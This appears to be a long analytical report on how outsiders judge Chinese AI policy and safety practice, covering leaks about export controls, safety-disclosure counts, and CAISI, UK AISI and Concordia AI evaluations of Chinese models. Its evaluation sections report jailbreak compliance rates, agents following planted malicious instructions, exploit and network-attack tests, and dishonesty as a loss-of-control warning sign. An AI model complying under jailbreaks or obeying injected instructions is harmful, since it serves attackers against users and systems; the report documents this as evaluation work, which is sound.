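Readers could still misread the draft after it was published. It covers the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three tests: at least 10²⁶ operations of training computation, at least two trillion parameters, or a place in the global top ten. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, ChinaTalk found that the largest Chinese training runs had used about a fifth of that computation and that only four recent Chinese models passed the parameter test. The draft separately covers models trained on "important data", which Chinese regulators define broadly as data whose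 leak could endanger national security or public safety. But *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), in The Straits Times, joined the data test to the parameter test with "and". A reader could conclude from the article that a three-trillion-parameter model trained on ordinary data needs no licence. JT&N treats the two tests as separate grounds for control.

This case probably makes unnamed sources look more reliable than they are. Outsiders can check a leak about a proposal against the published text if officials go ahead with it, but an abandoned proposal usually leaves no public text. Many instructions to companies are never published either. In August 2025, three news organisations described closed meetings about Nvidia's H20, an AI chip made for the Chinese market. According to the Reuters report in Mint's *China cautions tech firms over Nvidia H20 AI chip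 purchases, sources say*, officials had asked companies to justify their purchases but had not ordered them to stop. Bloomberg reported official notices that discouraged use of the chip, mainly for government work. The Information reported that the CAC had ordered ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to suspend Nvidia purchases altogether. The three accounts may concern different meetings, or one spoken message that listeners understood differently. Without a published order, outsiders could not tell which account was right. They face the same problem with reports of unpublished safety tests at DeepSeek.

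### Safety, technology leakage or bargaining

The commerce ministry gave its reasons in answers to journalists, reproduced in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). It warned that hostile groups could use AI to attack infrastructure, defence and government systems, and said it wanted to keep AI under human control. The ban on malicious-code technology fits these reasons well, but the top-ten test does not, because a model can qualify by ranking highly for usage or training efficiency, neither of which makes it dangerous.

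Two of the Reuters sources also said Chinese authorities were deeply concerned that Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, could exploit software vulnerabilities and that Washington might use it against China. This is rare testimony about how officials privately see a risk from frontier AI. But Chinese export controls would not keep an American model out of Chinese networks, so the worry explains spending on cyber defence better than it explains the controls.

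The evidence of concern about technology leaving the country is stronger. The Financial Times sources said the meetings covered foreign acquisitions, and the draft contains a matching provision. Officials may also have had a recent case in mind. In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese-founded AI agent start-up that had moved to Singapore, and in April 2026 China's state planner ordered Meta to unwind the deal. ChinaTalk argues that the registration rule on changes of ownership "effectively codifies" that decision.

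ChinaTalk sorts the AI items into those that mainly protect intellectual property and those that mainly protect state security, but cautions that Xi does not separate the two. It quotes him telling a 2020 Politburo study session that intellectual property protection bears on national security. He said this six years before the draft, so it can't show what he thought about exporting AI models, but it is a good reason to doubt that the controls have a single motive.

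The case for bargaining is the weakest because it is inferred from timing and precedent. No source in the Reuters report, or in its summary of the Financial Times's reporting, mentioned bargaining. A commentary in the Hong Kong outlet HK01, *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* (2026), presents the controls as a way for China to match American restrictions with leverage of its own. The precedent is from 2020, when Beijing added algorithms to the catalogue after the Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business. Ryan Etzcorn, a consultant whom The Straits Times quoted in October, also read the choice of industries as a signal to the West. The ministry denies targeting any country, but it would do so whether or not bargaining was the motive.

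Outsiders also struggle to tell why companies acted as they did. In November, Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had released models with weaker offensive cyber abilities. Alibaba had also kept back the weights of its newest flagship Qwen model. The article links these decisions to the government's signals about AI risk, including the draft ban. But Z.AI, one of its examples, carried out its security review of GLM-5.3 before releasing the weights in August, two months before the public notice. Z.AI may have acted on what it heard in the ministry's meetings, or for reasons of its own. Companies in a closed consultation can change their products before outsiders know that a rule is coming, so an observer who compares company behaviour before and after the public notice could miss some of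 the rule's effect.

### Leaked documents

Leaked files can contain much more detail than a conversation with an unnamed official. Several large leaks in 2024 and 2025 had some bearing on AI:

- In February 2024, someone posted several hundred files from I-Soon, a hacking contractor that worked for Chinese police, on the code-sharing site GitHub. They included sales material for a system to monitor and steer discussion on Twitter.
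- In March 2025, the news site TechCrunch reported on a database that a security researcher had found unprotected on a Baidu server. It held 133,000 examples for a language model that flags politically sensitive content. TechCrunch could not establish who had built it.
- In August 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University described about 400 pages from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, on using AI for targeted influence campaigns. The files included profiles of members of the US Congress. GoLaxy denied the allegations.
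- In September 2025, journalists and human rights groups published findings from more than 100,000 documents belonging to Geedge Networks, which sells internet filtering and surveillance systems to governments.

All four concern censorship, surveillance, hacking or influence operations, and none is mainly about frontier risk. They support the common claim that leaked Chinese documents on AI seldom deal with catastrophic risks. But these are only prominent cases from two years, and nobody keeps a complete register of leaks, so there is no sound basis for estimating the percentage that do.

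Leaks would probably reveal more about censorship and surveillance than about frontier risk even if Chinese officials wrote about frontier risk every week. Censorship and surveillance involve many contractors, who send sales presentations to many clients and keep large datasets on servers that they sometimes fail to secure. An internal assessment of whether a model could escape control might be a ten-page report that a few dozen people read on a restricted network. An employee with a grievance is also more likely to expose spying on dissidents than a competent safety test, and a foreign editor is more likely to publish it. University groups already publish much of the technical research on frontier risk, so it doesn't need to be leaked. Officials may also write little on the subject, but outsiders can't tell from the leaks whether they do.

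Investigators authenticate leaked files by checking details that a forger would struggle to get right. They examine file dates and metadata, check names and phone numbers against company registers, and compare contracts with public procurement records. For government documents, they also check the serial number, secrecy marking and drafting conventions. In the I-Soon case, two employees told the Associated Press that the company and the police were investigating the leak, and security researchers matched internet addresses in the files to earlier hacking campaigns. In March 2025, American prosecutors charged eight I-Soon employees and two Chinese police officers, which further supported the files' account of the company.

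An authentic document can still contain false claims. A contractor's brochure is good evidence of what the contractor wanted to sell to a police department, but much weaker evidence that the product worked. Someone could also add a few forged pages to thousands of real ones, so investigators need to check the specific pages behind a serious allegation as well as the collection as a whole.

### Secrecy law and who still talks

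China has widened two laws that affect conversations with foreigners. One is the Counter-Espionage Law, whose revised version took effect in July 2023. The law previously covered state secrets and intelligence, and it now also covers other "documents, data, materials and items" related to national security and interests. It doesn't define those interests, so someone who shares an unclassified file with a foreign organisation can't be sure they aren't breaking the law.

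The revised State Secrets Law followed in May 2024 and included "work secrets" for the first time, although civil servants already had a duty to protect them. Work secrets are matters that an agency produces or obtains in its work that are not state secrets but would have "certain adverse effects" if disclosed. Agencies must protect them under separate rules. An official's notes from a consultation on AI exports could easily qualify.

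Enforcement began before these revisions, so the revisions alone do not explain the growing caution of Chinese contacts. Police detained Dong Yuyu, an editor at the Party newspaper *Guangming Daily*, in February 2022 while he was having lunch with a Japanese diplomat. A Beijing court sentenced him to seven years for espionage in November 2024. In May 2023, two months before the new espionage law took effect, state television publicised raids on Capvision, a consultancy that arranged paid calls between clients and industry experts. Chinese AI researchers could see the risk from these cases without reading either law.

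This will probably change who talks to foreign researchers, as well as how many people do. Serving officials and employees of sensitive laboratories risk the most by talking. Academics with permission to meet foreigners can still do so, but they have good reason to stay close to published positions. Interviews will therefore tend to confirm the official documents, partly because the people who might contradict them have stopped accepting invitations.

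This problem especially affects work on frontier risk. An engineer can describe how an app labels AI-generated pictures without touching on national security, but a test of whether a model can attack a power grid bears on it whatever the result. A foreigner who asks about such a test is asking for the sort of data that the 2023 revision covers.

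## What Chinese laboratories disclose about safety

When a developer publishes its safety tests, outsiders can learn about them without a leak or a willing interviewee. China's leading developers seldom publish theirs. In October 2026, the American research firm SemiAnalysis reported that it had reviewed 857 models from nine Chinese companies and found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%. The figure is good evidence that these companies disclose little, but some people already treat it as evidence that they rarely test, which is much harder to support.

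### The SemiAnalysis count

*Beijing Will Not Pace the Frontier*, a SemiAnalysis newsletter article, reviews models that Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI, MiniMax and StepFun released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. Many readers will know its findings only from a Reuters report, which The Indian Express carried.

The Arabic news site Arab48 gives the most detailed press account of the method in *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026). The researchers listed 741 product models and 116 research models, and recorded each one's release date and licence, and whether its weights were available. They then searched launch notes, technical reports and model cards (documents in which developers describe a model) for safety results.

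SemiAnalysis counted a result if it was a number or a substantive finding about a specific model. The result could concern harmful output, privacy, refusals, dangerous capabilities, or jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). A single toxicity score would apparently have been enough. SemiAnalysis didn't count a company's general claim that it had evaluated a model or trained it to be safe.

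| Releases | Number | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| Published result tied to a named model | 31 | 3.6% |
| of which available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| of which published after launch | 16 | 1.9% |
| of which timing not reported | 6 | 0.7% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |
| In neither group | 13 | 1.5% |

Reuters gives the totals of 31 and 813 but doesn't explain the remaining 13 releases. For these, the company may have made only a general claim, or published a result that the researchers couldn't match to a version. In either case it would have said something, but not enough to meet the definition. Counting all 13 as disclosures would raise the rate to only 5.1%, so the gap hardly affects the finding.

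SecurityLab's *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (2026), in the Russian technology press, is the source for the figure of 16 late results. It gives no date for the results of six of the 31 releases, perhaps because the researchers couldn't establish when they appeared.

SecurityLab reports that, of the nine models with results at launch, only four had documents describing how safely the model behaved, and only three had documents covering its ability to help with cyberattacks or biological threats. According to Reuters, SemiAnalysis found no major Chinese developer that had released a frontier text model with public tests covering all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks.

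Developers have disclosed slightly more about reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, than about other models. They have published no results for 93% of reasoning models, compared with 94.9% of the whole sample. SecurityLab, however, calls reasoning models the most noticeable gap because of the 93% figure.

The article's headline wrongly claims that China "threw out" safety rules to beat Silicon Valley, since no such rule existed. SemiAnalysis notes that China's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users, and don't require frontier developers to assess risks according to a model's capabilities or to publish the results. Both SemiAnalysis and the article itself warn that developers may have run internal checks.

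### What the 3.6% depends on

Developers often release a model in several sizes, along with versions adapted for coding, chat or other uses. SemiAnalysis did not extend a flagship model's result to its other sizes and versions, so a company's disclosure rate depends partly on how it divides its work into models. A company that released a model in eight sizes and published tests of only the largest would have a rate of 12.5%, while one that released a single model and published the same tests would have a rate of 100%. SemiAnalysis warned readers not to rank companies by these percentages, because companies name and divide their models differently.

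The strict rule makes sense for refusal rates, because a smaller or modified version can refuse fewer harmful requests than the flagship, so the published rate may not apply to it. The rule is less convincing for dangerous capabilities. If the largest model in a family can't help someone make a pathogen, the smaller ones probably can't either, and a developer could reasonably test only the largest.

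A count by model family would show how much counting each release separately affects the rate. If the 857 releases belonged to 200 families (an invented number) and 25 of those had at least one published result, the rate would be 12.5%. That would still be low, but anyone who took "3.6%" to describe 857 separate flagship models would be mistaken. The research models have much less effect. Leaving them out would raise the rate only to 4.2%, even if all 31 disclosures concerned product models.

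Hardly any developer anywhere published tests for dangerous capabilities in 2021 and 2022, so releases from those years are weak evidence of current practice. Results for the newest models may still be on the way. For the 16 late results, the median delay was 42 days and the longest was 349. Models released after 4 August 2026 had been out for less than the median delay when the count closed. Some of them will probably move out of the "no disclosure" group, and repeating the count in a year could show how many.

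SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for American developers. Reuters notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports or similar documents for some of their major launches. These three companies very likely disclose more about their flagship models than Chinese companies do. But comparing the 3.6% figure for all Chinese releases with a selection of famous American models doesn't show how large the difference is. A fair comparison would include every small and experimental American model since 2021, which would put the American rate well below 100%.

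### What silence proves

A company that publishes no test results may have run no tests, or it may have kept the results to itself. The first explanation is more likely if companies that run tests usually publish the results.

In a hypothetical group of 100 laboratories, 50 test their models for dangerous capabilities, and the other 50 don't test and publish no results. If 10% of the testers publish, 45 testers and all 50 non-testers stay silent, so a silent laboratory picked at random has a 45 in 95 chance, or 47%, of being one that tests. If 80% of the testers publish, only ten of them stay silent, and the chance falls to 10 in 60, or 17%.

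In general, if *p* is the probability that a laboratory tests before anyone looks for its results, and *d* is the share of testers that publish, then:

P(tests, given silence) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

| Share of testers that publish | Starting at 20% | Starting at 50% | Starting at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 47% | 78% |
| 50% | 11% | 33% | 67% |
| 80% | 5% | 17% | 44% |

In the top row, finding no published results barely changes anyone's estimate of whether a laboratory tests, so two observers who disagreed beforehand would still disagree by almost as much. In the bottom row, even someone who began 80% confident that the laboratory tests should think it slightly more likely that it doesn't.

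Repeated silence about safety testing isn't necessarily stronger evidence that a laboratory doesn't test than a single silence. If a laboratory that tests decides separately at each release whether to publish its results, and does so 10% of the time, ten silent releases in a row lower the probability that it tests from 50% to 26%. But if its policy is never to publish, the later silences add no evidence beyond the first. Most of the 813 silent releases come from companies that released many models, so an observer shouldn't treat them as 813 independent pieces of evidence.

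### Whether companies test without publishing

For tests of political and other content, the top row is clearly closer to the truth. The filing developers make before a public launch requires a lot of testing that outsiders never see. According to ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*, the safety assessment runs to more than 100 pages, and the Wall Street Journal has reported that developers test a model's answers to between 20,000 and 70,000 questions. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Sheehan says companies spend the overwhelming majority of their compliance time on political content and social issues. A company that publishes nothing about these tests has very probably run them anyway.

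Much less evidence exists on dangerous capabilities, but the late results in the SemiAnalysis count offer a rough clue about safety tests in general. SecurityLab reports the timing of 25 disclosures, nine of which were public at launch. If the companies also ran the other 16 sets of tests before launch, at most 36% of tested models had public results on launch day. The share would be lower if companies also ran tests they never published. At 36%, if there was an even chance that a company had tested a model before launch, that chance falls to 39% when the company publishes no results on launch day. The press accounts of the count don't establish when the companies ran the 16 sets of tests, and the calculation fails if they ran them only after launch.

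A few remarks from people inside the companies also suggest that some safety work goes unpublished. A researcher who trains AI agents at a Chinese laboratory told visitors that their team takes some of its cues on safety from Western institutions such as METR, an American organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own (Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*). Model cards don't include this kind of information. But one researcher's remark about a team's influences is weak evidence that a company tests its models before release.

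Other evidence suggests that the laboratories may have little testing to disclose. In *GLM-5.3*, a commentary for Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert estimates that Z.AI probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic often take months. He thinks Chinese laboratories keep improving their benchmark scores during the time American ones spend on pre-release testing. Interviewees in Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* gave the impression that laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance obligation.

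These two observations affect the starting estimate of whether a laboratory tests, not how much its silence counts as evidence. Someone persuaded by Lambert might start at 20% instead of 50%. If only 10% of testers publish, the missing documents would lower that estimate only to 18%, so nearly all of the drop from 50% would come from the speed of the releases. An observer can therefore reasonably doubt that most Chinese laboratories test thoroughly for dangerous capabilities, but the 3.6% figure shouldn't be the main reason.

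Companies also sometimes have a commercial motive to publish. Z.AI announced that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a benchmark of how well a model finds known security flaws, ahead of leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). A high score appeals to customers who want to secure their software, though it also worries people concerned about attacks. Few customers would pay for a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons, so companies are probably less willing to publish those results. A lack of published cyber results may therefore be more informative than a lack of biological ones.

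### DeepSeek's late results and unpublished tests

DeepSeek released R1, the reasoning model that made it famous abroad, in January 2025. It published no substantial safety evaluation of the model until that September, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed paper on R1 with safety results in the supplement. An observer who looked during those roughly eight months would have found no such evaluation, but would have been wrong to conclude that DeepSeek would never publish one.

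*Nature* News reported that DeepSeek added information about R1's safety and training data in response to the referees' comments. If so, some of these results became public because of peer review, and DeepSeek might have disclosed less if it had published only its own technical report. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* also uses the supplement as a source for DeepSeek's account of its training data, including the admission that some web pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models.

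DeepSeek has published some unflattering safety results. According to Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*, a newsletter article from China Media Project, DeepSeek's technical papers show a jailbreak rate up to three times that of comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI. DeepSeek claims that a "risk control system" has dealt with this. Lingua Sinica doubts that the system works, because its writers easily got past the safeguards on DeepSeek's own website. Even if it does work there, people who download the model's weights and run them on their own computers presumably don't get it. Readers of the disclosure therefore need to know whether a result describes the model alone or the model with the company's filters.

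So DeepSeek does publish some bad results, at least when peer reviewers are involved. This affects the calculation above, because if a company hid every bad result, its silence after a test would more strongly suggest that the result was bad.

Less is certain about DeepSeek's tests for frontier risks. In a public document on its models and training, DeepSeek says it carries out safety evaluations and simulated attacks and is developing internal risk-management systems. The statement gives no results for any particular model, so SemiAnalysis would not have counted it. In September 2025 the South China Morning Post, citing an unnamed source, reported that DeepSeek had also evaluated its models for "frontier risks" without publishing the results.

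If the report is accurate, DeepSeek tests for dangerous capabilities but says nothing publicly about it, so a laboratory's silence doesn't show that it runs no tests. But the report rests on an anonymous account that outsiders can't check. They also don't know which versions DeepSeek tested, whether it tested them before release, what it found, or what result would have made it delay a release. Without those details, confirmation that the tests took place would show that someone at DeepSeek was interested in the risks, but not that the tests could have changed what DeepSeek did.

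Observers sometimes assume that if a company has published no safety tests, it ran none. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asserts that Chinese companies do not test for dangerous capabilities before deploying new frontier models, and then points to the lack of documented safety testing at DeepSeek. The claim may well be true of most of the companies, but missing documents can't establish it, and at least one report contradicts it in DeepSeek's case.

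### Checking the 2024 commitments

The commitments that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and other Chinese companies signed in December 2024 gave outsiders something specific to check. No independent body appears to have published an audit of whether the signatories kept them. The SemiAnalysis count doesn't show whether they did, because a company could test its models as promised without publishing anything.

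The same data could still support a modest check on disclosure. Someone could split each signatory's releases at December 2024 and compare the share with published results before and after. Most of the work is already done, because SemiAnalysis recorded the release dates. A rise would be consistent with the commitments having some effect, especially if companies that didn't sign showed no similar rise. The comparison would need care, because public attention to AI risk was growing over the same period and there has been less time for late results to be published for the newest models.

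In 2026 CAICT invited Chinese companies to register their models for safety assessments in June and July, after which it planned to issue certificates and publicise the results (ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*). These results would be stronger evidence than a company's description of itself, because CAICT assesses the models. But companies choose whether to register, and those that expect to do badly can stay away, so a list of certified models would be a poor guide to the industry as a whole. How useful the list is would also depend on whether CAICT names the models that fail.

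### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, grades companies in its AI Safety Index. Unlike SemiAnalysis, it assesses American and Chinese companies together. In the December 2025 edition, an independent panel of experts graded eight companies, three of them Chinese.

None of the eight companies scored above the C range. The Chinese companies all scored in the D range, with Alibaba Cloud lowest at D-minus, according to Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud also received failing grades on safety frameworks, the documents in which a developer explains which dangers it watches for and how it will respond. Neither had published one, nor had Z.AI.

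These grades depend heavily on what companies publish. One of the index's evidence sheets, the Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), records which risks each company tested for, which benchmarks it used, and whether it ran its final tests on the version it released. The sheet marks any point that a company's documents don't cover as "Not Mentioned". That wording is accurate, but a panel member grading a column of such entries has little to go on except the absence of evidence. A company that ran extensive private tests could therefore get the same entries, and much the same grade, as one that ran none.

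A safety framework is partly a public promise, and outsiders can't hold a company to a promise they haven't seen, so it's fair to mark a company down for not publishing one. It's less fair to treat the grade as a measure of how much testing the company does internally. The index and the SemiAnalysis count rely on much the same kind of evidence, so their agreement confirms that Chinese companies publish little, but it isn't independent evidence that they test little.

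The panel gave Chinese companies credit for some things that China's rules require. According to the index, as quoted by Asia Financial, duties to label AI-generated content and report incidents, along with voluntary standards on risk management, give these companies "stronger baseline accountability for some indicators" than Western ones. This credit mainly reflects what regulators have done, and doesn't show that a given company handles incidents well.

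The grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) are also based only on evidence collected up to 8 November 2025. The index noted that Z.AI had indicated it was developing a plan for existential risk, but it does not cover what Z.AI did in 2026.

### GLM-5.3 and changes in 2026

In August 2026, Z.AI introduced GLM-5.3, which it had trained to find software vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company first gave access to selected security partners, also in controlled environments, and delayed releasing the weights because of the cybersecurity risk. A delay has the most practical effect at this stage because a developer can't take back a model's weights or monitor how people use them once it has released them.

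A delayed release is better evidence of conduct than a pledge because outsiders can see it happen and it puts the company at a disadvantage. Z.AI competes partly by giving developers models they can download and run, and every week of delay gave its rivals an opportunity. But it published the weights before the end of August, so the delay seems to have done it little harm. Z.AI also supplied the reason for the delay, and limited early access can help market a product as well as contain a risk.

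GLM-5.3 also stands out in the SemiAnalysis count. SecurityLab reports that, of the nine models with safety results at launch, it came closest to a proper assessment of cyber or biological capabilities. Z.AI is therefore willing to publish at least some tests of this kind, which makes the gaps in its disclosure more telling than the same gaps at a company that publishes nothing. If it had run equally thorough tests for biological risks and loss of control, it would have had less reason than most to withhold the results.

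*The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety* (Inferential Gap, 2026) counts the staged release as one of two major safety moves Z.AI made in little more than a month. The other was what the newsletter called a billion-dollar bet on interpretability, the study of how models work internally. The money could pay for important research, but an announcement of spending is closer to a pledge than to a test result. Outsiders can judge the investment better once Z.AI publishes findings or uses them to decide whether to release a model.

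It's also too early to treat Z.AI as typical, or to rule out the commerce ministry's private meetings as a reason for its caution. A stronger sign of change would be several developers publishing comparable tests each time they launched a model, including models without impressive cyber scores to advertise.

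## Testing Chinese models from outside

If a developer releases a model's weights, outsiders can test the model themselves instead of waiting for the developer to publish results. Anyone with enough computing power can measure what the model can do in a dangerous field, or how often it refuses harmful requests. They don't need a translator or permission, and another laboratory can repeat the test to check the result.

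### One evaluation, step by step

The US government tests Chinese models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) examines an open-weight model that Z.ai released on 16 June.

The evaluators downloaded the model's weights from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and ran them on CAISI's own cloud servers. They chose a compressed version, which stores the model's numbers less precisely, because Z.AI seems to serve that version to its users. To check that the compression and their settings hadn't hurt the model's performance, they reproduced two of Z.AI's published scores, one in science and one in mathematics.

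The cybersecurity refusal test had 30 requests on subjects such as sabotage and evading defences. Each had a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, because much of the same work is legitimate when a company does it to its own systems. CAISI sent the requests first without a jailbreak and then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on each model.

AI graders judged whether each reply fully complied. CAISI also measured how many relevant details the reply contained, because a jailbroken model may agree to help and then write nothing useful. The best jailbreak did tend to make GLM-5.2's answers less detailed.

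CAISI also ran the same tests on American models from OpenAI and Anthropic, with the companies' filters on, as they are for the public. The Chinese models had no added filters, because someone who downloads the weights doesn't get any. This is a fair comparison of what a malicious user would face, but a less fair one of how well each company trained its model to refuse, since some of the American refusals may have come from the filters.

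GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 requests. But CAISI also gave it ten longer tasks, with up to 300 turns to build an attack on a known flaw in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The tasks were not framed as openly malicious, and GLM-5.2 refused none of them. In biology, it answered sensitive questions more often than the American models but less often than the other Chinese ones. CAISI scored those answers for compliance and detail, not accuracy, so a detailed but wrong answer would still have counted against the model.

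Tests this small can't measure a refusal rate precisely. If a model complied with 3 out of 30 requests, its true compliance rate on similar requests could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 27%. A model that refused a quarter of all exploit tasks would still have about a 6% chance of refusing none in a set of ten. CAISI also describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because users can alter downloaded weights to remove the refusals. It didn't test any altered versions.

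### The American and British evaluations

In a call for action against Chinese AI developers, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, counts five CAISI reports on Chinese open-weight models since January 2025 (CNAS, 2026). The published evaluations differ a good deal in what they cover.

| Models | Published | Capability | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Best US model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks | Weak under jailbreaks |
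| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 | No result for harmful requests; political censorship tested |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | About eight months behind US models | No result |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier | Mixed |
| Kimi K3 (with the UK) | July 2026 | Above GLM-5.2 on cyber, well below the best US models | Did not prevent cyberattack tasks |

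CNAS calls the safeguards of Chinese models "consistently weak". The CAISI series gives only limited support for this, because two of the five evaluations report no results on harmful requests and the fullest test had mixed results.

The best-known figures come from the first evaluation. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, against 8% for the American models. Agents based on that model were also 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from the user's task. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives the jailbreak results as 95 to 100% for DeepSeek and 5 to 12% for the American models. Both accounts show a very large gap, but NIST's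 94% falls just below TechRepublic's range for DeepSeek, so either they use different measures or one is wrong.

To combine scores from many benchmarks, CAISI uses item response theory, a method developed for marking exams. It estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task from the record of which models solved which tasks. The probability that a model solves a task is then:

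P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. CAISI scores models on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves 90% of the time, V4 Pro would succeed about 39% of the time.

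A single lag figure can hide differences between fields. CAISI put GLM-5.2 six months behind the American frontier overall but about four months behind in cybersecurity. The first analysis by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cybersecurity found that the gap had shrunk in 2026 (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*).

UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together and published their results a week after its launch on 16 July. They ran only selected cyber tests because of the way the model was hosted (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 browser flaws, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. It never achieved the most serious outcome, which is running code of the attacker's choice on the target. The leading American models did so on an average of 20 of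 the 41 flaws.

The evaluators also had K3 attack a simulated company network with about 20 machines, a job that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average it reached step 17 of 32, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. This shows K3 can do it, but one success in ten is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%. The network also had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a route for an attacker to follow.

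Uren's (2026) *Chipping Away at Chinese AI Risks*, an article for Lawfare, soon dropped these qualifications. It cited the joint evaluation for the claim that K3 was roughly equivalent to American frontier models from six months before. Uren was writing about hacking, but his sentence doesn't limit the comparison to cyber capabilities. The evaluation's written findings also contain no six-month figure, although a reader could have estimated one from its trend chart. The evaluators placed K3 on that chart using ExploitBench alone and warned that its position was less certain than those of other models.

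### Concordia AI's risk monitoring platform

Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore, tests Chinese and foreign models side by side on its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. The platform's first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered models from 15 developers and four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control.

The platform gives each model a Capability Score and a Safety Score for each kind of risk. Capability benchmarks test skills such as finding software flaws and correcting laboratory protocols, while safety benchmarks test behaviors such as refusing harmful questions and resisting 31 kinds of jailbreak. The Risk Index rises with the Capability Score and falls with the Safety Score. The table illustrates this with a simplified formula, capability × (100 − safety) / 100, which is not Concordia AI's own.

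| Invented model | Capability | Safety | Risk index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's model | 50 | 60 | 20 |
| This year's, with equally good safeguards | 80 | 60 | 32 |
| This year's, with better safeguards | 80 | 75 | 20 |

The index for the second model is 60% higher than for the first, although its developer hasn't weakened any safeguards. The third developer has improved its safeguards considerably just to keep the index where it was. The Safety Score is therefore the better measure of a company's safety work, while the index is useful for judging how dangerous the model might be.

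Concordia AI's *10 key insights* reports that the cumulative maximum of the index rose in one year by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. A cumulative maximum is the highest value so far, so it can't fall even if the typical model became safer that year. The results for individual model families are more useful for judging Chinese developers. DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax spiked early in cyber, biological and chemical risk and then declined, while Tencent's Hunyuan rose steeply in biological risk. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude stayed low throughout.

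The loss-of-control measure is the hardest to interpret. It relies partly on an honesty test. Concordia AI treats dishonesty as an early warning sign because a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities or actions. But a model can give dishonest answers in a test without being able or inclined to escape human control.

According to AI Safety in China's summary, the report for the first quarter of 2026, released on 29 May, showed that safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety stagnated. Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July and announced in August that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Both findings could be right, because capability can grow faster than safeguards improve. But a new version can also change the benchmarks or the formula, so the rise shows a trend only if Concordia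 AI scored the older and newer models the same way.

### Why evaluators disagree about the same model

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most malicious cyber requests. The non-profit SaferAI found that the model refused none of its offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The results probably differ because CAISI's 30 requests were openly malicious, while SaferAI gave the model tasks to carry out. GLM-5.2 also refused none of CAISI's own exploit tasks, so the two evaluators mostly agree, even though their headline results give very different impressions of the model.

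SaferAI also couldn't finish its cyber test on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model kept refusing. CAISI avoided this problem in its capability tests by using versions of the American models with the companies' filters disabled. An evaluator without that access may be comparing a Chinese model's full abilities with only the tasks an American model doesn't refuse.

Disagreements about capability often come from the choice of benchmarks. By DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro was about two months behind the best American models, while CAISI estimated eight. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and some of its tests weren't public, so developers couldn't train on them. This makes its estimate more credible than DeepSeek's, though another fair selection of benchmarks could give a different lag.

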